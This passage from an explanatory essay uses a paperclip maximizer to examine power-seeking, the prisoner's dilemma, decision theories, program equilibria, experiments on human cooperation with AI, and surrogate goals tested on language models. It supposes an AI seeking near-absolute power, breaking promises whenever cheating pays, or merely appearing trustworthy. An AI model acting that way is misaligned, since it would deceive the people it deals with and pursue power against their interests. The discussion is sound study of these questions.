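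Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power can always predict which one an agent whose goals are unknown will prefer. A four-outcome version of his proof shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents.

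| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of its one good outcome. Neither position is more powerful overall, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

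This difficulty shrinks as power becomes more complete. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could be better for it, whatever it wanted. Nobody will have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it would be nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

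Tarsney leaves open the possibility that an agent dislikes seeking power for its own sake, although if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect this than to expect that it enjoys seeking power. Gaining power also need not mean taking it from others. If a group of friends will all agree to whatever pizza toppings any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Even so, the stakes are high, and Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

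The good behaviour of florists is therefore weaker evidence about machines than it seems. Scruples and limited appetites restrain people, but so does a lack of opportunity. Hardly anyone has had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling all the world's steel, so we do not know how many people would turn it down. A paperclip maximizer choosing between trying for the steel and a guaranteed billion paperclips would try for the steel at any odds better than one in a thousand.

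## Should you cooperate with it in a prisoner's dilemma?

A paperclip maximizer that can't seize all the steel has to deal with others who own some of it. Game theorists often study such dealings with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Many people feel that decent, sensible players would cooperate. That feeling comes from experience with other people and may not apply to a player who values only paperclips.

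### Why defection dominates

In the usual story, police hold two criminals in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A prisoner who testifies takes one year off their own sentence and adds two years to their partner's.

| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 1 year each | 3 years for you, none for your partner |
| **You testify** | none for you, 3 years for your partner | 2 years each |

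If your partner stays silent, testifying gets you no prison time instead of one year. If your partner testifies, testifying gets you two years instead of three. Testifying therefore dominates silence, meaning it is better for you whatever your partner does. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both testify and serve two years each, although you would have served only one year each if you had both stayed silent. In the general form of the game, staying silent is called cooperating and testifying is called defecting.

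The story works only if each prisoner cares about nothing except their own sentence. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people can't really pretend to be that selfish, any more than a jury can pretend not to know how events turned out. People have a sense of fairness and some sympathy even for a stranger, so they look for mutual cooperation rather than a way to trick their partner.

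If you care more than half as much about your partner's sentence as about your own, you have no dilemma and should stay silent. Suppose you count each year your partner serves as *w* years of your own. If your partner stays silent, the weighted total is 1 + *w* years if you stay silent and 3*w* if you testify. If your partner testifies, the total is 3 years if you stay silent and 2 + 2*w* if you testify. In both cases, silence gives the lower total when *w* is above 1/2.

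### Lives against paperclips

Yudkowsky's version removes the sympathy by making the other player a paperclip maximizer from another universe. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humans can produce S only by working with the maximizer, which wants it for making paperclips. Just before the passage between the universes collapses, each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. The maximizer cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot influence it by offering to make paperclips here or threatening to destroy them.

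| | Maximizer cooperates | Maximizer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The payoffs have the same structure as the prison sentences, but cooperating no longer feels fair. It means giving up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips, and Yudkowsky specifies that the machine would feel no pain or sense of betrayal at losing them. By the same arithmetic as before, sympathy would give humans a reason to cooperate only if they valued a paperclip in another universe at more than half a billion lives.

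The substitution suggests that much of the ordinary intuition for cooperating comes from concern for the other player. But both players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since humans would rather save two billion people than one billion and the maximizer would rather have two paperclips than one. If it is foolish for two prisoners to reason their way to an outcome they both dislike, it seems just as foolish here. Yudkowsky does not say in the post what humans should do, and when a reader assumed he would defect, he replied that he had not said so.

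Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the numbers in a payoff table are supposed to include everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. He said most textbooks explain this correctly and students misunderstand it anyway. Yudkowsky answered that this misunderstanding was his complaint. He argued that teachers can repeat that the numbers stand for utility, but students will keep thinking of years in prison until they have an example in which the outcomes described match the utilities. Hanson said he would still start an introductory class with the prisoners, because the story is simple and vivid.

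They disagree mainly about teaching. Hanson's point also affects how we interpret experiments, because researchers can control how much money each player receives but not how much the players care about each other. A volunteer who cooperates for a few dollars may care enough about the other player to make cooperation the best choice, so we can learn little from that volunteer about how to play against a paperclip maximizer.

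### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a reason to cooperate that does not depend on sympathy. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues as follows:

1. Ideal reasoners who face the same problem reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13 correctly.
2. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma are ideal reasoners, they will therefore both cooperate or both defect.
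3. Each player does better if both cooperate, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter denies that one player mysteriously influences the other. The other player's answer could already be in a sealed envelope on the table. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 also changes her mind about what the other child wrote, but she doesn't think the other child's answer has just changed. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on.

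Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends, asking each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter expected most to cooperate, but fourteen defected. The defectors received $43 each and the six cooperators $15 each.

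Few of the cooperators whose reasons he reports used his argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would enjoy $3 earned by cooperating more than $10 earned by defecting. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

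Hofstadter's reason for cooperating might not persuade even ideal reasoners. If they always give the same answer, one can't cooperate while the other defects, but they could still both defect. A defender of dominance will say that defecting is correct, so ideal reasoners will all defect and mutual cooperation was never possible for them. One of Yudkowsky's readers made this objection to a similar argument about the maximizer, calling the argument circular.

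Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game that shows another weakness. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. Holding back seems obviously right until you wonder whether one of the others might hesitate, and then whether they are all wondering the same about you. If each of the other nineteen independently holds back with the same probability, holding back pays more on average only when that probability is above about 89%. Hofstadter calls this worry "reverberant doubt", and he thinks clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones.

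### Three decision theories

The superrationality argument depends on whether you should treat your own choice as evidence about the other player's. Decision theorists disagree about this.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Suppose the humans think the maximizer will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then saves an average of 2*q* billion people, while defecting saves an average of 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* billion. Defecting saves a billion more whatever *q* is. Since the humans can't affect the maximizer's choice, a causal decision theorist defects, even against an exact copy of themselves.

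Under evidential decision theory, an agent compares how well things would go on average given each choice. If the maximizer makes the same choice as the humans with probability *p*, whichever choice that is, then cooperating saves 2*p* billion people on average. Defecting saves one billion if the choices match and three billion if they don't, an average of *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p* billion. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is greater than 0.75. When *p* is 0.9, cooperating saves 1.8 billion people on average and defecting saves 1.2 billion. When *p* is 0.6, these figures are reversed.

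This calculation counts every life equally. If humans instead valued outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved, they would be less willing to risk saving nobody, and the threshold would rise to about 81%. A paperclip maximizer doing the same calculation would get a threshold of 75%, because it values every paperclip equally.

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may be running in more than one place. Under the theory, an agent should choose the output that would have the best results if produced everywhere the procedure runs. An agent facing its exact copy should cooperate, because the same procedure produces both choices.

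Functional and evidential decision theory can disagree when the players' choices match for a reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose the passage between the universes gives off radiation that makes any mind near it trusting on some days and suspicious on others, and neither player can tell which kind of day it is. The humans' choice is then evidence about the day, and so about the maximizer's choice. Under evidential decision theory, the humans should take that evidence into account, but under functional decision theory they should ignore it unless the two players also use the same procedure.

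| Other player | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of you | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| A stranger whose choice is unrelated to yours | defect | defect | defect |
| A different kind of mind whose choice matches yours 90% of the time because of the radiation | defect | cooperate | defect |

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to doubt causal decision theory even when there is no second player. The slides for his *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* describe an example from his work with Caspar Oesterheld in which an agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has already put $3 in each box it expected the agent not to open. At most one box is empty, so a causal reasoner must think that at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. Opening that box therefore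 seems worth at least $1.50, so the agent pays. But there is a 75% chance that the predictor foresaw the choice and left that box empty, so the agent gets back only 75 cents on average.

An evidential reasoner would refuse the offer. The causal reasoner can predict that it will lose money, and would pay 20 cents the day before to avoid the offer. This counts against causal decision theory but doesn't settle the matter, because Conitzer has also designed bets that cost an evidential reasoner money. In those bets, someone wakes in rooms of different colours and can't remember having woken before.

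### Are humans and the maximizer similar enough?

Humans and the maximizer can think alike despite having different goals. If we replace lives and paperclips with plain numbers, both players face the same problem. The evidential argument depends on how closely their ways of choosing are connected.

The argument for cooperating depends on how much more likely the maximizer is to cooperate if the humans do, which a single probability that their choices match may not show. Suppose the maximizer cooperates with probability *a* if the humans cooperate and *b* if they defect. Cooperating saves 2*a* billion people on average and defecting saves 1 + 2*b* billion, so cooperating is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/2. If the maximizer cooperates 90% of the time whatever the humans do, they would save 2.8 billion people by defecting and only 1.8 billion by cooperating. Among friends, reliable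 kindness is a good reason to be kind in return, but here the humans save more people by defecting if the maximizer's cooperation doesn't depend on theirs.

A maximizer that followed causal decision theory would always defect, so *a* and *b* would both be zero. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out such a maximizer, because the thesis is about goals rather than decision theories. High intelligence might lead every agent to the same decision theory, but human experts who have studied these problems for decades still disagree about which one is right.

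Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about this too. One suggested that any mind successful enough to be worth dealing with must share our rationality to some extent, but was unsure whether this applied to minds with such different origins. Another replied that we would need to know much more about a particular machine before expecting its choice to mirror ours.

If we pick two of Hofstadter's twenty friends at random, the chance that they made the same choice is only about 56%, but with his payoffs the evidential argument for cooperating needs a chance of more than 71%. The friends had similar backgrounds and had read the same letter, so there is little reason to expect humanity and an alien machine to match more closely. Human reasoning is also messy, and a committee deciding for four billion patients might be swayed by something as irrelevant as wanting to finish early.

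The two players' decision procedures could match more closely if humans let an AI system choose for them. Yudkowsky allows for this, since his first player can be humanity or an AI that shares humane values. Two machines with different goals might use almost the same decision procedure, and they might be able to check whether they do.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

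A program can be written to cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both humans and the maximizer submit this program, they save two billion people and make two paperclips. If the maximizer submits anything else, the humans' program defects and the maximizer gets one paperclip at most, so it has no reason to switch. This cooperation doesn't require either side to sympathize with the other or guess how similar they are.

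This program is weak because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

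Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, which in outline is:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof of P. The logical system it uses can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
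3. By Löb's theorem, any system of this kind that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot. If the logical system proves only true statements, it contains no proof that such a program cooperates, so FairBot defects too. This argument assumes FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs, but Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

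Oesterheld found a simpler method, which Conitzer also describes. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and makes the same choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another simulation, until one cooperates immediately and all the others copy it. If the probability is 1%, this takes 100 steps on average. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get an average payoff of 1.02 instead of 2.

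This is the best case for cooperating with a paperclip maximizer, but it requires each side to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Humans have no readable code, so they would have to hand their choice to a program. The maximizer must also need the humans' cooperation, because a machine that could take all of substance S would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed. If both sides submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching alone, so that is also a program equilibrium.

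### Playing more than once

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile for players who can't read each other's code. Suppose humans and the maximizer play the same game repeatedly, with a probability *d* of another round after each one. Both sides play grim trigger, cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever. A maximizer that keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − *d*) paperclips in total. If it defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more.

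The maximizer needs no loyalty or gratitude to cooperate here, so an observer could easily mistake it for a friend. But if both sides knew which round was the last, the maximizer would have nothing to gain by cooperating in that round, whereas a friend might cooperate anyway. If both sides expect defection in the last round, cooperating in the round before can't earn any later reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument requires each side to be certain how the other will reason, and a small doubt can make early cooperation worth trying.

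### How people treat machines in experiments

Researchers have compared how people treat human and artificial partners, but they have not tested people against a paperclip maximizer. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, most of whom played a single game for small amounts of money. The researchers told each participant whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

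In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned 70 points each and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector earned 100 and the other player got nothing. The researchers also used several related games. In the trust game, the first player can take a safe 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for the second player alone. Chicken is like the prisoner's dilemma except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating too. At the end of the reciprocity game, the first player chooses whether to share with a partner who has just taken a risk out of kindness.

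| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last move | 43% | 22% |

Mistrust doesn't explain these differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% of participants expected a human partner to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person but only 54% with an AI. In the stag hunt, where participants would have lost points by betraying a cooperative partner, they treated people and AIs about equally. In the reciprocity game, they felt much less guilty about exploiting a kind AI than a kind person.

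These results fit Yudkowsky's view that fellow feeling supports much of the cooperation between people. The evidence is strongest in the trust game, because the difference in the prisoner's dilemma only just passed a one-sided test of significance. But more than a third of participants cooperated with a machine that would not benefit from the points. Some may have acted out of habit, and others may have felt some sympathy for it.

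The pattern also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 42% with an AI. As second players in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed in Japan, so the Japanese participants may still have exploited machines a little more than people.

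Other experiments have given mixed results. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation with human and artificial partners in single games, but less cooperation with artificial partners in repeated games, even though the machine was playing on behalf of a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that people facing an AI made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games tested.

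People's willingness to cooperate also depends on the machine's character. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The AI partners were language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where "fair" meant balancing their own interest against the common one. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with both the selfish agents, which most closely resemble a paperclip maximizer, and the cooperative agents, which almost never defected.

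In repeated games, conversation can remove the difference between how often people cooperate with an AI and with a human. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people, most of whom played against the language model GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not communicate, and in 84% when they could chat once before each series of rounds. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, but this gap had mostly closed by the last few series.

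This high rate of cooperation does not show that people cared about the machine. With the payoffs in this experiment, two purely selfish players using grim trigger could sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round was at least 35%. A paperclip maximizer could therefore have cooperated just as often if it were playing for wire to make paperclips.

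## Would it keep a promise or give in to a threat?

Many deals are between parties who will never deal again. For example, a supplier may deliver a machine today in return for a promise of payment next month. People make such deals partly because they expect guilt or pride to hold the buyer to the promise. They also give in to some threats because they expect an angry person to carry them out. A paperclip maximizer has no guilt, pride or anger, so it is natural to expect it to break its word whenever that would produce more paperclips, and never to give in to a threat out of fear.

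### How emotions make words believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will refuse it, and a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a commitment, which means he has made his future action certain, or credible to others, in advance.

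The seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, since that person collects nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000. A threat backed by strong emotion is harder to cancel with a payment. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling (1980) adds in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a rational person can have good reason to want to be less rational. Parfit illustrates this with a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so the robber can no longer get anything by threatening him.

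The economist Robert Frank used this idea to explain why people have emotions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, points out that a blush can expose a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage in dealings that require trust. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the argument to other feelings. In the summary by Collins (2012), *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt restrains people when they calculate that they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it. These feelings can also be ruinous. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recalls that the book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, for which the killers suffered revenge in turn.

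*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an experiment in which one player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. Before the offer, the second player sent a demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, a demand most people would believe anyway, her expression made no difference. Anger therefore seems to work by making a doubtful threat credible. However, the second player was an actress following instructions, so at least some people can fake the signal.

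An emotion changes what a person will do and lets others see the change. An agent without emotions needs something else that does both. A deposit would work. If the maximizer leaves 1,500 paperclips with a trusted third party, and loses them unless it hands over the 1,000 it owes, honoring the debt leaves it with more paperclips than defaulting would. Courts and the hope of future business can have the same effect, but a deal with none of these is a harder case.

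### The hitchhiker

Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward for a lift, but he can pay it only once he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because paying will then only cost him money. The driver can see this and leaves him there. He can't solve the problem by deciding at the roadside to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He would have been better off if he had been trustworthy.

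The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this kind of case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished a "straightforward maximizer", which always takes the act that is best for it at the time, from a "constrained maximizer", which keeps mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them too. Gauthier thought people can judge each other's dispositions imperfectly but with some accuracy. Constrained maximizers can therefore make profitable agreements that exclude straightforward maximizers, so he concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer.

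Suppose a supplier offers a paperclip maximizer a machine that will make 10,000 paperclips, in return for a later payment worth 1,000 paperclips. An agent that keeps its word nets 9,000. If the supplier recognises a would-be cheat beforehand with probability *q*, and then refuses to deal, an agent that would cheat expects 10,000 × (1 − *q*). Keeping its word is the better choice when *q* exceeds 0.1. The threshold is low because the payment is small compared with the gain. If the payment were 6,000, *q* would have to exceed 0.6.

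Suppliers can also mistake an honest agent for a cheat. If they do so with probability *r*, an honest agent earns 9,000 × (1 − *r*) on average, and honesty pays only when *q* exceeds 0.1 + 0.9*r*. When *r* is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.28. A supplier who can't tell honest agents from cheats will turn both away equally often, and then the cheat always does better. Parfit likewise notes that it may be best merely to appear trustworthy, but he sets this possibility aside by imagining cheap and accurate lie detectors.

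### After the machine arrives

When the payment falls due, the maximizer already has its machine, and paying can only reduce the number of paperclips. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagrees. In his example, you and he share a desert island, and you force him to work for you by threatening to blow it up. You always carry out your threats. He makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and he lets you see this. Threatening him is now pointless, so his slavery ends. One day you forget that he ignores threats, and you threaten to blow up the island unless he gives you a coconut. He refuses, and you both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational for him to acquire the disposition, because the risk was small and the benefit great, but that it was not rational to act on it when refusing meant death.

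In *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) interpret Frank's theory as a version of Gauthier's and conclude that it has the same faults. The game theorist Ken Binmore had objected to Gauthier that players who can fix and display their dispositions are playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma, one in which cheating may not benefit them. Their cooperation therefore does not show that cooperating is rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

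These objections seem right about rationality, but they matter less to the supplier, who needs to predict what the maximizer will do next month. If the maximizer reconsiders every act by asking which one will cause more paperclips, it will not pay. It can foresee that it won't pay and that a supplier who can tell will refuse to deal. It therefore has a reason to change its program before the negotiation so that it will pay, since 9,000 paperclips are better than none. If it follows functional decision theory, it might pay without that change.

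A person would find this much harder. Parfit suggests that people who wanted to believe it is rational to keep costly promises might have to hire hypnotists to instill the belief and make them forget the treatment. A maximizer's promise could therefore be more reliable than a person's, but only if others can check the maximizer's program. If they can't, they are right to distrust it as they would any partner with no conscience.

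### Threatening a paperclip maximizer

The threat of torture would not influence a paperclip maximizer, and disgrace would matter to it only if it lost business as a result. But it would respond to a threat against paperclips. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to melt down a million of them, and the maximizer thinks there is a 30% chance that she will do so if she isn't paid. If paying would remove the danger and invite no further threats, the maximizer would pay up to 300,000 paperclips. A proud person might refuse even when paying was the smaller loss, but the maximizer would not refuse out of pride.

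The machine's own threats can be hard to believe. Suppose it threatens to wreck a rival's mine and the rival ignores it. Attacking would then use up steel and gain nothing, so an agent that decides act by act won't attack unless it has a reputation to maintain. An angry person might attack anyway, so people have more reason to fear an angry person's threat than the machine's, unless the machine has found a way to commit itself.

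Victims can commit themselves too. Schelling notes that England once punished people severely for paying off pirates who raided the coast. He adds that a secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they can't prove how they voted. Parfit thinks that if everyone were transparent, it would probably be best to become someone who keeps promises and ignores threats.

But the two sides can make incompatible commitments. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and can bind themselves absolutely by signing. The buyer signs a letter offering at most $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Neither can give way, so there is no sale. Similarly, if a blackmailer binds herself to carry out her threats before learning that the maximizer has bound itself to ignore them, she will melt down the paperclips.

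### Why commitment may be easier for software

Schelling notes that a buyer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. A program can be such an agent if its owner can lock its instructions and show them to the other side. Programs that read each other's code can also make their cooperation depend on what they read.

Software can also commit itself in small steps, by raising the probability that it will cooperate and then waiting for a reply. A person can't easily do this. Conitzer describes two programs, Red and Blue, in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brings 2 each, mutual defection brings 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Red first adds a line of code that makes it cooperate with 40% probability. If Blue refuses to add a similar line, Red will defect in the remaining cases, and Blue will get at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6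 × 1 = 1.8. If they keep taking turns adding such lines, both become almost certain to cooperate, and Blue gets nearly 2. Red risks little by going first, because its average falls only from 1 to 0.6 if Blue defects.

Readable code can also be a disadvantage, because a maximizer whose code shows that it gives in to threats gives others a reason to threaten it. Conitzer opens with a cartoon in which one self-driving car asks another whether the second car's occupant would take over and pull aside if tailgated. The second car's evasive reply gives the answer away, and the first car tells it to move.

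### Surrogate goals

One proposal accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them less harmful. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that threats will target that goal instead of something that matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob could instruct his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

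Suppose a paperclip maximizer refuses one threat in five and loses 500 paperclips each time it refuses. Refusals then lose it an average of 100 paperclips per threat, on top of whatever it hands over when it gives in. If it adopted a surrogate goal and blackmailers threatened that goal instead, the average loss of 100 paperclips would disappear, but it would still lose what it hands over when it gives in.

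A blackmailer who finds both threats equally effective might still threaten the paperclips, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an agent could also commit to giving in to the original kind of threat less often. Baumann adds in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that others must believe the agent really has the new goal, and that the goal must not distract the agent when there is no threat. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, which is unlikely to turn up by accident.

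Yudkowsky objects that such an agent would not be stable. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the first one. Baumann replies that the agent could also care about keeping its modified goals, but admits that this may not be a satisfactory solution.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Just telling the models to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which a model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version without seeing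 the original.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Without special instructions, some models never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

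### When two single-goal agents fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides could have shared. The same puzzle arises for a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer that want the same 100 tons of steel. Suppose a fight would destroy 20 tons, the winner would take the other 80, and each has an even chance of winning. Each would get 40 tons on average by fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

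Fearon's first explanation is private information. If each agent thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 tons from a fight, and no division of 100 tons can give both that much. They could compare their strength honestly, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its own.

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the staple maximizer is growing stronger, and by next year the paperclip maximizer will have only a 20% chance of winning a fight. A fight will then be worth only 16 tons to the paperclip maximizer, and its rival can use this to renegotiate any division they agree on now. The paperclip maximizer may therefore prefer to fight today, for an average of 40 tons. Fearon also considers prizes that the parties can't divide, but he gives this explanation less weight because they can often draw lots or compensate the side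 that goes without.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, suggested in 2019 that AIs could avoid such conflicts by merging. They would build a successor whose utility function is a weighted sum of theirs and hand everything over to it. Suppose the two maximizers hold 50 tons of thick wire and 50 tons of thin wire. A ton of thick wire makes two crates of paperclips or one of staples, and a ton of thin wire makes one crate of paperclips or two of staples. If they split both kinds evenly and work separately, each makes 75 crates of its own product. A successor that valued the crates equally would make 100 of each.

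Trade could achieve the same result as merging two agents into one that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. But merging also addresses the commitment problem, because neither original agent remains to break the agreement. People can't merge their aims this way. Two countries can sign a treaty, but a later government can abandon it.

When all the wire is the same, maximizing a weighted sum of two linear goals again puts all of it into one good, so even slightly more weight on paperclips would mean no staples. The two agents could instead toss a coin to decide which goal gets everything. A 50% chance of all 100 tons is worth the same to each agent as 50 tons for certain, whereas most people would insist on the certain 50 tons.

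Agents that merge must also bargain over the weights or the odds. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why agents may fail to compromise even if they can make binding agreements. In a game of chicken, each side may expect the other to swerve, so neither will accept a compromise that gives it less than it expects to win. They propose changing the payoffs without deciding who wins. In their example, one player has an extra move that gives the other player 8 and itself nothing. That player would never choose the move on its own, but the two can agree to use it and divide the 8 between them.

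| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

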